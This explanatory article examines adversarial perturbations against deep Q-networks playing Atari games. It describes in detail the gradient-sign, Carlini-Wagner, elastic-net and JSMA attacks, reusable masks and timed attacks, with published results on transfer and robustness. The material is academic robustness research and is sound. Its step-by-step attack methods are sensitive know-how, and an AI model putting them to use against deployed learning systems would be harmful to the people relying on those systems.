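# Adversarial perturbations and non-robust features in deep Q-networks

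## How a deep Q-network chooses its moves and how its input is perturbed

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that plays a video game by estimating, from the latest screen images, how much reward each available move will bring. It then takes the move with the highest estimate. DQNs are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the method in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), training a network on each of seven games for the Atari 2600 console. The name also covers close variants such as double DQN, which computes its training target slightly differently.

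An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a network's input, computed to alter the network's output. Researchers first studied these perturbations in image recognition, where a change too faint for a person to notice can make a network mislabel a photograph. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tested them on game-playing networks, including DQNs, in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* and found that these networks also failed under changes no viewer would see. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret these failures.

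### From the screen to a move

An Atari screen measures 210 by 160 pixels, in colour. Mnih and colleagues turn each frame grey, shrink it, and crop it to 84 by 84 pixels, which roughly covers the playing area. A single frame does not show which way a ball is flying, so the network receives the last four frames stacked together, or 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. Huang and colleagues scale each number to lie between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and all sizes below use that scale. The format has barely changed since. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) still train on grey frames of 84 by 84 in *JAXtari*, a rewrite of the Atari games for faster hardware.

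The 2013 network passes these numbers through two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture (16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, then 32 of 4 by 4), and then through a layer of 256 units. Its last layer has one output per valid move, between 4 and 18 depending on the game. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. As long as no hidden unit's total changes sign, every output is therefore a weighted sum of pixels, which the attacks exploit.

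Each output is a Q-value, the estimated total discounted reward from taking that move now and playing well afterwards. Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. With γ at 0.99, a point that arrives 50 steps from now counts for about 0.6. The greedy action is the move with the highest Q-value, and the network plays it outside training.

Training starts from random weights θ. The program plays, stores what happened, and repeatedly draws a past step from memory: the frames $s$, the move $a$, the reward $r$ and the frames $s'$ that followed. It then adjusts the weights by

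$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^{-}) - Q(s,a;\theta)\,\big]\,\nabla_\theta Q(s,a;\theta)$$

where α is a small step size and θ⁻ is an earlier copy of the weights. The bracket holds the prediction error. It compares the old estimate for the move with a slightly better informed one, namely the reward that actually came plus the discounted value of the best move available next. Repeated over millions of frames, the update trains the network to predict future reward, with every gain in score counted as +1 and every loss as −1.

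The formula has no terms for a ball or a paddle, so training can give weight to any pattern in the 28,224 numbers that reduces the prediction error, whether or not it relates to the rules of the game. The network can still play very well. In Pong, the Atari version of table tennis, the 2013 network won by an average of 20 points in games to 21, while random play lost by 20.4 and an expert human player lost by 3.

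### What counts as a small change

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on such systems, distinguishes the true state of the environment from the observation that reaches the player. An attacker could tamper with the environment, the rewards, the moves or the trained network, but the perturbations discussed here change only the observation. The ball's actual position in the game and the best move stay the same.

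A perturbation η is the list of changes to the input numbers, and calling it small requires a way to measure its size. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe the usual measures and concede that none matches human perception perfectly. Huang and colleagues use three measures and set the limit on each from a single number, ε. The table gives the limits for ε = 0.001, one of the values they tried.

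| Measure | Formula | Limit at ε = 0.001 | What the limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any pixel (L∞) | $\max_i \lvert\eta_i\rvert$ | 0.001 | Every pixel becomes lighter or darker by a quarter of one grey level |
| Euclidean length (L2) | $\sqrt{\sum_i \eta_i^2}$ | 0.168 | The same faint change everywhere, or one pixel shifted by 43 grey levels |
| Total change (L1) | $\sum_i \lvert\eta_i\rvert$ | 28.2 | 28 pixels go from black to white and the rest stay as they were |

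A grey level here is one step of an 8-bit image, which stores brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. A change of 0.001 is smaller than that step, so saving the altered frame as an image would round it away. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue that no sensible classifier should respond to differences finer than the precision of its data. This precision also limits the practical threat, because an attacker making such a small change would have to change the numbers on their way into the network and couldn't just show a camera an altered screen.

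The last row of the table describes a very different kind of change. Pong's ball covers only about two pixels of the reduced frame, so a budget of 28 is more than enough to draw a second ball. Huang and colleagues show a case where the best L1 perturbation did roughly that. It drew a fake ball below the real one, and the network missed the real ball and lost the point.

### The fast gradient sign method

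Goodfellow and colleagues derived the simplest attack from a linear model, in which the output is a weighted sum of pixels with weights $w$. If no pixel may change by more than ε, adding ε to each pixel with a positive weight and subtracting ε from each pixel with a negative weight increases the output the most. The increase is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

With 28,224 inputs, that sum is large. If every weight has the same size $m$ and ε is 0.001, the output rises by about 28$m$. Random noise of the same strength, which moves each pixel up or down with equal probability, mostly cancels out and typically changes the output by about 0.17$m$. The aligned change has 168 times the effect (the square root of 28,224), although the two would look equally faint. The ratio is smaller for real weights because they vary in size, but this is the basic reason a computed perturbation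 can do damage where random noise does none.

A deep network is not linear, so the method treats it as if it were near the current input. It takes a loss $J$, a number that grows as the output gets worse, and computes the slope of $J$ with respect to each pixel by backpropagation, the same procedure that training uses for the weights. The perturbation is

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x)\big)$$

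For a photograph, $J$ measures how badly the network predicts the correct label. A game frame has no correct label, so Huang and colleagues use the network's own greedy action instead, assuming that a well-trained network usually picks a good move.

This substitution causes a problem specific to DQNs. If the Q-values of three moves are 1.00, 0.98 and 0.90, the greedy rule selects the first move with certainty, and it keeps doing so as the input changes until another move has the highest Q-value. For almost all inputs, a slight change to a pixel therefore has no effect on the choice, so the slope is zero and the formula gives no direction for the perturbation.

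Huang and colleagues solve this by passing the Q-values through a softmax, a function that turns scores into shares adding up to 1:

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{Q(x,a)/T}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(x,b)/T}}$$

They set the temperature $T$ to 1. In the example, this gives shares of about 35, 34 and 31 per cent, and even a slight change in any Q-value changes them. They use the softmax only to compute the perturbation. When the network plays, it still chooses the action with the highest Q-value.

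For one set of frames, the whole attack runs as follows:

1. Compute the Q-values and note the greedy action $a^*$.
2. Turn the Q-values into softmax shares and set $J = -\log \pi(a^* \mid x)$, which grows as the greedy action loses its share.
3. Compute the slope of $J$ for each of the 28,224 inputs.
4. Raise each input by ε where the slope is positive and lower it by ε where the slope is negative.
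5. Give the altered frames to the network, which plays the greedy action for them.

The L2 version keeps the relative sizes of the slopes and rescales the whole list to the permitted length. The L1 version changes the pixel with the steepest slope as much as possible, then the next steepest, until the total change reaches the permitted limit.

Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, writes the same loss directly in Q-values. At temperature 1 it is

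$$J(x) = \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(x,a)} - Q(x,a^*)$$

and a line of calculus gives its slope:

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\nabla_x Q(x,a) - \nabla_x Q(x,a^*)$$

The step therefore brightens a pixel if doing so raises the weighted average of all the Q-values by more than it raises the Q-value of the greedy action. When the shares are as even as 35, 34 and 31 percent, the step hardly favours the second-ranked move over the last. It works against the current choice without targeting a particular replacement. The positions of the ball and paddles and the score affect the calculation only through what the network computes from the frames.

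Researchers disagree somewhat about how far the linear shortcut holds. Carlini and Wagner found that a classifier's score changes almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its perturbed version, with a correlation above 0.9. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the linear pieces along such paths, found significantly more in the gradient-sign direction than in random directions, and concluded that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. The findings are compatible, since a line with many small kinks can still be nearly straight. But they come from image classifiers, and the success of the gradient-sign method does not by itself establish why a DQN is so sensitive.

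A common refinement takes several small steps instead of one large one. After each step, it recomputes the slopes and limits the total change to each pixel to at most ε. Both methods are still commonly used. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library for testing reinforcement learning under attack, includes the one-step method and an iterated version that takes ten steps by default, and its worked example is an attack on a DQN.

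### Searching for the smallest change

The fast gradient sign method fixes the size of the change in advance and takes whatever damage results. Carlini and Wagner point out that its designers built it for speed and never meant it to find the smallest perturbation that works. Their own method turns the problem round by fixing the outcome and minimising the size. They wrote it for classifiers. With Q-values in place of the classifier's raw scores, and with any change of move counting as success, it becomes

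$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big\{Q(x',a^*) - \max_{a \neq a^*} Q(x',a),\; -\kappa\Big\}$$

where δ is the perturbation, and the altered pixels must stay between 0 and 1. On the unaltered frame, $f$ equals the action gap, the difference between the highest and second-highest Q-values. It falls to zero when a rival draws level. The constant κ says by how much the rival must then win before the search stops pushing, and κ = 0 asks only for a tie.

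The constant $c$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. If it is too small, the search leaves the picture unchanged, and if it is too large, the search produces a flip without keeping δ short. Carlini and Wagner run the search for 20 values of $c$, repeatedly halving the range to approach the smallest value that still produces a flip. They also round the result to whole grey levels and, if rounding has undone the flip, adjust pixels one at a time to restore it. Most earlier work had skipped this step.

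The length of the δ that the search finds is an upper bound on the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the chosen action, since the search may have missed a shorter one. In experiments on double DQNs, Korkmaz sets κ to 10, so the search looks for a perturbation that makes another action win by a clear margin. Those perturbations are therefore not the smallest that would change the choice.

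The search also doesn't test whether the new move is a bad one. Farama Foundation's *Pong* lists six moves: do nothing, fire, right, left, right with fire, and left with fire. In the rewritten version of the game described below, adding "fire" doesn't affect the paddle and only speeds up the ball if the paddle is touching it. A flip from "right" to "right with fire" is therefore harmless on most frames. A search for the nearest rival may well find that flip, so the number of flips doesn't measure how many points are lost.

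Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, extended the method to favour perturbations that touch fewer pixels. Their elastic-net attack adds the total change to the quantity being minimised:

$$\min_{\delta}\; c\, f(x+\delta) + \beta \lVert\delta\rVert_1 + \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2$$

With β = 0, this is the Carlini–Wagner problem. The extra term makes the changes sparse because, after each step, the search resets any pixel within β of its original value to that value and moves every other altered pixel towards its original value by β. Penalising squared length alone does not make the changes sparse, because the penalty on a very small change is almost zero, so faint changes remain across the frame. Chen and colleagues tested the attack on image classifiers, and Korkmaz later used it on DQNs.

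### The causal structure of a game

The causal structure of a game consists of the objects, positions and rules that determine the next state and the reward. Researchers often draw it as a graph. In *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025), arrows run from the player's move and the parts of the current state to the reward and the parts of the next state.

A few variables are enough to describe the state of a Pong game in full. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) read six from the console's memory: the height of the player's paddle, the height of the opponent's paddle, the ball's two coordinates, and the two scores. A full description also needs the ball's velocity, which determines where the ball goes next and which a player can work out by comparing frames.

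The rules can be read in the published source code of JAXAtari, the rewrite by Delfosse and colleagues, which is meant to match the original game's behaviour but not to copy the cartridge bit for bit. The ball moves by its velocity at each step and rebounds from the top and bottom walls. When it hits a paddle, it reverses, and its new vertical speed depends on which fifth of the paddle it hit. The opponent's paddle moves two pixels towards the ball's height on seven steps out of eight. When the ball gets past a paddle, the other side scores a point. The reward is the change in the score difference, and play ends at 21.

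Some things on the screen correlate with reward without producing it. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the example of a lever that opens a door and a light that comes on when the door is open. Only the door brings reward, but a learner that has always seen the two together may credit the light. Pong has a subtler case. The opponent's paddle chases the ball, so its height roughly indicates the ball's height, and a network could lower its prediction error by inferring the ball's height from the paddle's. That would be a shortcut, a cue that correlates with the right move in training but doesn't make the move right. The opponent's paddle is still part of the causal structure because it affects whether the ball comes back, but it doesn't determine where the ball is.

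The input can also leave out something that matters. Mnih and colleagues let their networks act on every fourth frame in every game except Space Invaders. The lasers in that game blink at a rate that made them invisible at that interval, so training could not have made the Q-values depend on them. The researchers used every third frame for that game instead.

What a successful attack shows about the network depends on which of these definitions is used. If an L1 perturbation paints a second ball into the frames, a careful human player might be fooled too, and the network's mistake suggests, if anything, that its Q-values do respond to balls. An L∞ perturbation of 0.001 doesn't add or move any object, so a player who relied only on accurate measurements of the ball and the paddles would make the same move before and after. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial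 State Perturbations* (2026), a study of Q-learning under bounded changes to the input, cites evidence that such changes often leave the meaning of an image intact.

A flip under so faint a change therefore shows that the network is not that player, but not how the two differ. The Q-values may rest partly on non-robust features, which are patterns that help prediction in training but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. In that case, part of the network's skill comes from something other than the game's causal structure. Alternatively, the Q-values may follow the ball and the paddles, but through filters so imprecise that a faint pattern across the background shifts the estimates, and with the top two moves so close in value that a slight shift swaps them. Both explanations predict that tiny changes will flip moves, so telling them apart takes evidence about which pixels matter, how large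 the gaps between Q-values are, and what happens when someone changes the game itself.

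## Small pixel changes that flip the chosen move

Huang and colleagues measured how many points a trained network loses under these perturbations, and whether the loss depends on the training algorithm. They trained networks on each of four Atari games (Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Chopper Command) with DQN and two other algorithms, TRPO (trust region policy optimization) and A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). TRPO and A3C train a network to output a probability for each move instead of a Q-value. All the networks had the same layers as the 2013 DQN, so differences between them come from the training method, not the network's shape.

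For each game and algorithm, they trained five networks from different random weights. They kept at most three, all of which had scored within 80 per cent of the maximum over the last ten training iterations. For some pairings, such as A3C on Seaquest, only one network qualified. The selection matters because the attack treats the network's greedy action as the right move, which makes little sense if the network plays badly. Each reported score is an average over ten plays of the game.

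The score fell by half or more in many cases when no pixel changed by more than 0.001. Networks trained with each of the three algorithms lost points, but DQNs were generally the most vulnerable, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

The experiment used a small sample, with at most three networks per pairing and ten games per result, and did not compare the perturbations with random noise. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) made that comparison and found computed perturbations an order of magnitude more effective than noise against A3C networks playing Pong. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) attacked DQNs on seven games and averaged each score over far more games, 1,000. The table gives its results for random noise, for an attack that aims to make the greedy action less likely, as that of Huang and colleagues did, and for a learned attacker described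 below.

| Game | Largest change per pixel | Normal score | Random noise | Push away from greedy action | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −10 | −21 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 9 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 3,820 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 1,650 | 819 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 221 | 30 | 0 |
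| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 53 | 19 |

Noise had almost no effect except in Seaquest, where scores already vary by thousands of points from game to game. In Pong, a perturbation a fifth as large as the one Huang and colleagues used turned a perfect record into a losing one.

The same experiments tested A2C, a close relative of A3C, on five of the games, and the results support their ranking of the algorithms. In Pong, RoadRunner, Alien and Tutankham, the learned attacker reduced the DQN's score by a larger share than the A2C network's, while using a smaller perturbation on the DQN. The Seaquest results can't be compared this way because the attacker made changes ten times as large against the A2C network.

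### Changes smaller than one grey level

Every perturbation in the table is smaller than one grey level (1/255, or about 0.0039), and the 0.0002 used in Pong is about a twentieth of a grey level. An ordinary screen could show neither these changes nor the 0.001 used by Huang and colleagues.

These results may therefore show only that a DQN goes wrong on pixel values that fall between grey levels. Its choice of move might still be stable on any frame that a real display could produce.

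Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, attacked DQNs (double and dueling variants) with an iterated gradient method that could change each pixel by at most 1/255, one full grey level. For networks trained to reduce the average absolute prediction error, with no defence, scores fell from 21 to −21 in Pong, from 33.9 to 0 in Freeway, from about 1,325 to 27 in BankHeist and from about 43,800 to 0 in RoadRunner. An earlier paper on the same method, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), also reports attacks at 3/255 and 5/255. In Pong and RoadRunner, these larger changes could lower the scores little or no further, because the 1/255 attack had already brought them to the minimum or within a fraction of a point of it.

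In one contrary result, Li and colleagues trained on squared prediction errors instead, and the Freeway network scored only 21.8 normally but still scored 21.7 under attack. Freeway is a game about crossing a busy road, and a network that kept walking whatever the traffic did would be just as steady, because a perturbation would have few choices to flip. Li and colleagues don't test this explanation, but a score that holds up under attack can come from a network whose moves depend little on the screen.

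### The invisible change and the fake ball

Huang and colleagues give two examples from Pong, an L1 attack that adds a fake ball and an L∞ attack that spreads an invisible perturbation over the whole frame. In both, the DQN picks a good move for the original frames but misses the ball when given the perturbed ones.

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines when a perturbation changes what a frame depicts. The depicted content is unchanged if the perturbed frame is closer to the true screen than to any other screen the game could produce under some way of playing. Otherwise, the perturbation has changed what the frame depicts.

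After the invisible change, the true screen is still the legitimate screen closest to the perturbed frame. Pong never shows two balls, so a frame with a fake ball as bright as the real one is equally close to two legitimate screens, one with only the real ball and one with only the fake. This makes the ball's position ambiguous, and the right move depends on that position. A human player who remembered the ball's path could still reject a fake that appeared out of nowhere.

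The fake ball is also weak evidence that the network's Q-values depend on the ball. The L1 attack contains no description of a ball and uses only the gradient of the loss, so the fake's shape and position came from the Q-values. Bright pixels in a ball-sized clump, near where a ball might be, had a stronger estimated effect than a perturbation of the same size elsewhere. But this is a single example picked for illustration, and Huang and colleagues don't count how often the attack produces a ball rather than something meaningless. They do report that, for the same ε, the L1 attack generally lowered the score the most.

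Sun and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated too much on faint changes spread over the frame, which rarely alter what an image means. Their attack uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce false frames that look realistic and fit the frames before them. In a driving simulator, it can erase a pedestrian from the car's camera view or show a sequence in which the car has already passed the crossing. Such attacks cut scores by more than half in various environments, even for systems with defences against faint perturbations. But they are weak evidence about a network's features, because a network that drives on when the crossing looks empty may be using the right features to interpret a false image.

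### Forcing a particular move

Huang and colleagues' attack pushes the network off its greedy action but doesn't choose the replacement. A month earlier, Behzadan and Munir (2017) had tested whether an attacker could choose the new move, in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*. They wrote their own version of Pong with three moves (up, down and stand still) and trained a DQN on stacks of four 80-by-80 frames. Each move does something different, so a flip always changes where the paddle goes, unlike the harmless swap between "right" and "right with fire" in the Atari version.

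At regular points during training, they copied the network and drew 100 random observations from its memory of past play. For each observation, they picked a random move other than the greedy one and tried to make the network choose it. They used the fast gradient sign method, with a fixed perturbation size, and the Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA). JSMA calculates how much changing each pixel would favour the target move over the others, then alters the most influential pixels until the network switches.

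JSMA succeeded on all 100 observations at every stage of training. The gradient sign method succeeded less often, and its success rate fell by about one percentage point for every 100,000 observations of further training.

The network was a modest player. After about 1.5 million iterations it won 51 per cent of its games against a simple computer opponent, so its greedy action was often nothing special to begin with. Behzadan and Munir also give no value for the fixed limit on the pixel changes, which makes their success rates hard to set beside the 0.001 of Huang and colleagues. And this part of the experiment counts flips on isolated frames, not points lost over a game. (They also perturbed frames while a DQN was still learning, and its reward fell and stayed down. That shows that an attacker can corrupt training, which is a separate matter from how a normally trained network reads a frame.)

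*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* describes a learned attacker that tries to force a DQN into moves that lose points. The attacker has two parts, called the director and the actor. The director is trained by reinforcement learning, with the DQN's lost points as its reward, and at each step it selects the move that should do the most damage over the rest of the game. The actor then computes a perturbation that raises that move's output above all the others, as far as the size limit allows.

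In Pong, perturbations of 0.0002 per pixel that pushed the DQN off its greedy action brought its score to −10. When the attacker chose the replacement moves, the score fell to −21, the worst possible result. In RoadRunner, the same change of attack took the score from 17,012 to 0. Targeting the move with the lowest Q-value on each frame was much less effective in Pong, where the DQN still won by 14 points. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* proves that such rules of thumb can miss the most damaging attack because they don't account for how the game unfolds. The 2017 scores therefore understate how much harm a perturbation of a given size can do.

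### Perturbations that carry over to other networks

So far the attacker has had access to the network's weights. Huang and colleagues also computed perturbations on one network and added them to the inputs of another network that played the same game. In some tests, both networks were trained with the same algorithm but from different random starting weights, so they also played through different episodes during training. In others, the algorithms also differed.

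The perturbations did the most damage to the network they were computed on, less to another network trained with the same algorithm, and least to a network trained with a different algorithm. Even across algorithms, they significantly lowered the score in most games, particularly at larger values of ε.

Behzadan and Munir trained a second DQN of similar design on the same stored experience from their version of Pong. More than 70 per cent of the perturbations computed on the original network also affected the second one. They don't separate perturbations that produced the intended move from those that only changed the choice, and they don't report how often random noise would have an effect.

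The transfer of adversarial perturbations between networks is hard to explain if each network's weak points are accidents of its own weights. A perturbation that exploited such an accident should affect other networks about as little as random noise does. Separately trained networks must therefore have something in common that the perturbation acts on. They may all have learned the same brittle features from the game.

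The experiments don't establish that much, because the networks had too much in common. They played the same game on frames reduced in the same way, and Huang and colleagues used one architecture for all three algorithms. Behzadan and Munir's second DQN even learned from the same stored frames as the first. Any of these shared factors could make the networks sensitive to the same perturbations. One way to separate the factors is to transfer perturbations between networks trained on different games, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021) did in experiments that belong with the brittle-feature view.

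Transfer also varies among the three size measures. With L1 perturbations, transfer between algorithms was nearly as effective as a direct attack for most combinations of game and algorithm. This is unsurprising if L1 perturbations often work by drawing objects, because any network that plays Pong well has to respond to a ball, so a fake one should mislead them all. In that case, good transfer of L1 perturbations would suggest that the networks share something sensible. Invisible L∞ perturbations transfer less well, but the fact that they transfer at all is more puzzling.

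Steering another network towards a chosen move looks harder than disrupting it. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *CopyCAT*, computed perturbations on four stand-in DQNs and used them to steer a fifth. The attack had some effect but was less efficient than one computed on the target. They call the result preliminary and warn that networks trained by the same algorithm may have very different boundaries between moves.

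### One pattern for every frame

*CopyCAT* mainly studies a different kind of reuse, in which the attacker computes one pattern, or mask, for each possible move and adds it to the incoming frame regardless of what the frame shows. To make the mask for "do nothing", for instance, Hussenot and colleagues collected 10,000 observations of the DQN at play and adjusted the mask to make the network as likely as possible to do nothing across all of them, while limiting the change to any pixel. During the game, the attacker only has to choose the move it wants and add the matching mask.

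To check how much control this gives, they had Rainbow, a stronger successor to DQN, choose the moves in Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid. With a limit of 0.04 or more per pixel, the masks made the DQN choose Rainbow's move more than 99 per cent of the time, and the DQN's score rose to Rainbow's level. The higher score is only a sign of control, since Rainbow was in effect playing the game. Matching Rainbow's score required near-complete control. In one setting the masks succeeded 85 per cent of the time, and the score never reached Rainbow's.

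Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, aimed at simple disruption and used much smaller changes. Their method records one game and keeps the frames on which the network's preferences among its moves are strongest. It goes through these frames one by one, and whenever the current pattern of pixel changes fails to flip the move, it finds the smallest addition that does, adds it to the pattern and trims the result to the size limit. It stops when the pattern flips the move on 95 per cent of the frames or after a maximum number of passes.

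One version of the pattern has a separate layer for each of the four stacked frames. At 0.004 per pixel, about one grey level, it cut the score by more than half in every test of DQN and two other algorithms on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. A stricter version adds the same layer to every frame. At 0.01 per pixel, it lowered a DQN's score from 21 to −19.8 in Pong and from 34 to 4 in Freeway. Random noise up to that size caused no significant drop.

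Reusing a perturbation also removes some practical obstacles. Computing the strict version for the Pong DQN took a little over two minutes, and adding it to a frame takes 0.027 milliseconds, while a new frame arrives about every 17 milliseconds. The fast gradient sign method is also quick enough, at 1.3 milliseconds, but it changes all four stacked frames, three of which are already in the network's memory by the time the attacker sees the fourth. An attacker using a fixed pattern needs no access to that memory. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, notes that reusable patterns are less effective than ones made for each frame but need no further computation once they exist.

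For the question of what Q-values rest on, the most informative variant is the simplest. Tekgul and Marchal also took the slopes of the loss at $k$ recorded frames, averaged them and used the sign of the average:

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x J(x_i)\Big)$$

Here $J$ grows as the Q-value of the greedy action falls. At 0.01, the averaged pattern reduced the DQN's score to −21 in Pong and 0.5 in Freeway. It should have done little harm if the slopes at different frames were unrelated, because it would then have lined up only weakly with any one of them. The network's sensitive directions must therefore be much the same from one frame to the next, wherever the ball or the traffic is.

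This result may partly reflect the games rather than a fixed weakness unrelated to play. Successive Atari frames share the same background and the same few objects, so their slopes should be similar. When Tekgul and Marchal tried the averaging method on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, it fooled a classifier on at most 30 per cent of them, compared with 78 per cent for the frame-by-frame method.

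A fixed pattern can also make the network lose at Pong without confusing it about the ball. The pattern may raise one move's Q-value on nearly every frame, and a paddle that keeps moving the same way loses almost every point. The masks in *CopyCAT* show that such patterns exist for each move. It is not yet known whether they work by resembling features the network has learned to detect.

Hussenot and colleagues attacked untrained DQNs with random weights and found them easier to steer than trained ones. The declining success rate in Behzadan and Munir's experiment is consistent with this. Some of the sensitivity is evidently present before the network learns any features from the game, which complicates any explanation based on learning alone. The same sensitivity may not survive training, however. An untrained network is unlikely to rate one move far above another, so a small perturbation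 may be enough to reorder them, and training could remove that weakness while adding a different one.

### Where small changes do less harm

The collapses described above all come from Atari games, and a DQN can be less fragile on other tasks. *RoAd-RL* summarises an attack by the average score over a range of perturbation sizes, scaled so that 1 means no loss. Under the one-step gradient attack, an undefended DQN kept 0.79 on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, and 0.97 on a highway-driving task. Under the multi-step version it kept 0.85 and 0.99. The network lost less of its score under the multi-step attack even though the extra steps should make flips easier to find, which is another sign that flipping a move does not necessarily make it a harmful one.

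The number of inputs probably explains part of the contrast with Atari. Standard LunarLander gives the network eight numbers, compared with 28,224 for Atari. The linear argument for the gradient sign method implies that the advantage of a computed perturbation over random noise grows with the square root of the number of inputs, which gives a factor of at most about 3 for LunarLander and 168 for Atari.

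But input size can't be the whole explanation. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked DreamerV3, which learns a model of how the game unfolds and carries a memory from frame to frame. It played Pong from colour frames of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers, and normally won by 21 points. With changes of up to 24/255 per pixel, more than nine times the 0.01 that ruined the DQNs' play, a single reused pattern in the style of Tekgul and Marchal cut that margin only to 18. The strongest attack, which recomputed its pattern on every frame, cut it to 3. Wang and colleagues report that much smaller changes barely affected the system.

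The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, because Wang and colleagues started their attack only after 200 steps and still counted the points won before that. They attribute DreamerV3's greater robustness to its running memory, which dilutes a disturbance to any one frame. But DreamerV3 is also trained differently from a DQN, so the experiment can't show that memory is the reason. It does suggest that a network can learn to play Pong perfectly from pixels without being as fragile as a DQN, and that the extreme sensitivity to tiny changes comes more from how DQNs learn and compute their Q-values than from anything the game requires.

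## Attacks limited to a few moments or a few pixels

Most of the attacks described so far disturb every frame, and much of that effort is probably wasted. In Pong, a wrong move while the ball is on the far side of the screen does no harm, because the paddle has time to recover. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) tried to disturb only the frames that matter, which they picked using the network's own outputs. Their results therefore also provide some evidence about what Q-values measure.

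### Choosing when to attack

In a game of $L$ steps, the attacker has to decide at each step $t$ whether to disturb the frame $s_t$ and, if so, with which perturbation $\delta_t$. Lin and colleagues represent the first decision by a switch $b_t$, which is 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise:

$$\min_{b,\,\delta}\; R(s_1 + b_1\delta_1, \dots, s_L + b_L\delta_L) \quad \text{subject to} \quad b_t \in \{0,1\}, \quad \sum_t b_t \le \Gamma$$

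Here $R$ is the expected total reward, and Γ is the number of steps the attacker may disturb, which is much smaller than $L$.

Nobody can calculate exactly which steps are best to attack in a game of realistic length. There are about 2.4 × 10²³ ways to place 25 attacks in just 100 steps, and the number of possible schedules grows exponentially with the length of the game. The attacker can't assess the steps one at a time either, because a changed move at step 10 alters the frames that follow.

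Lin and colleagues use a rule of thumb instead. They turn the Q-values into softmax shares at temperature 1, as Huang and colleagues did, and subtract the smallest share from the largest:

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s)$$

The quantity $c$ is called the relative action preference. The attacker disturbs a frame only if $c$ reaches a threshold β, so a lower β means more frequent attacks. The table gives the preference and, for comparison, the action gap for four sets of Q-values, each covering three moves.

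| Q-values | Softmax shares (per cent) | Preference | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.5, 0.0 | 57, 35, 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.02, 1.00, 0.99 | 34, 33, 33 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1.00, 0.99, −1.00 | 47, 47, 6 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| 0.20, 0.15, 0.00 | 36, 34, 30 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

With β at 0.3, the attacker would perturb the first frame but not the second. In the third row, the preference is large even though the action gap is small, because two moves are almost equally good and the other is terrible. A tiny perturbation would swap the top two. The Q-values in the fourth row are those in the first divided by ten. The order of the moves and their relative spacing are the same, but the preference falls from 0.50 to 0.07. A threshold that suits one game or network may therefore be useless for another.

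On the selected frames, Lin and colleagues use Carlini and Wagner's search to make the agent choose its lowest-rated move, and stop once no pixel has changed by more than 0.007, just under two grey levels. In the third row, the top two moves differ by only 0.01, but this attack would have to overcome the difference of 2.0 between the highest- and lowest-rated moves. A near-tie for first place therefore can't explain a success on such a frame.

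Lin and colleagues illustrate the rule with two moments from one game of Pong. At step 84, the ball is close to the paddle and the preference is high. A small perturbation changes the move from up to down, and the network then misses the ball. At step 25, the ball is far away and the preference is low, and a perturbation does not affect the score.

### Results in five games

Lin and colleagues ran the full test on Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command, with networks trained by DQN and by A3C. They varied β to find the lowest rate of attack that reduced the score as much as attacking at every step. On average, they needed to disturb 25 per cent of the steps.

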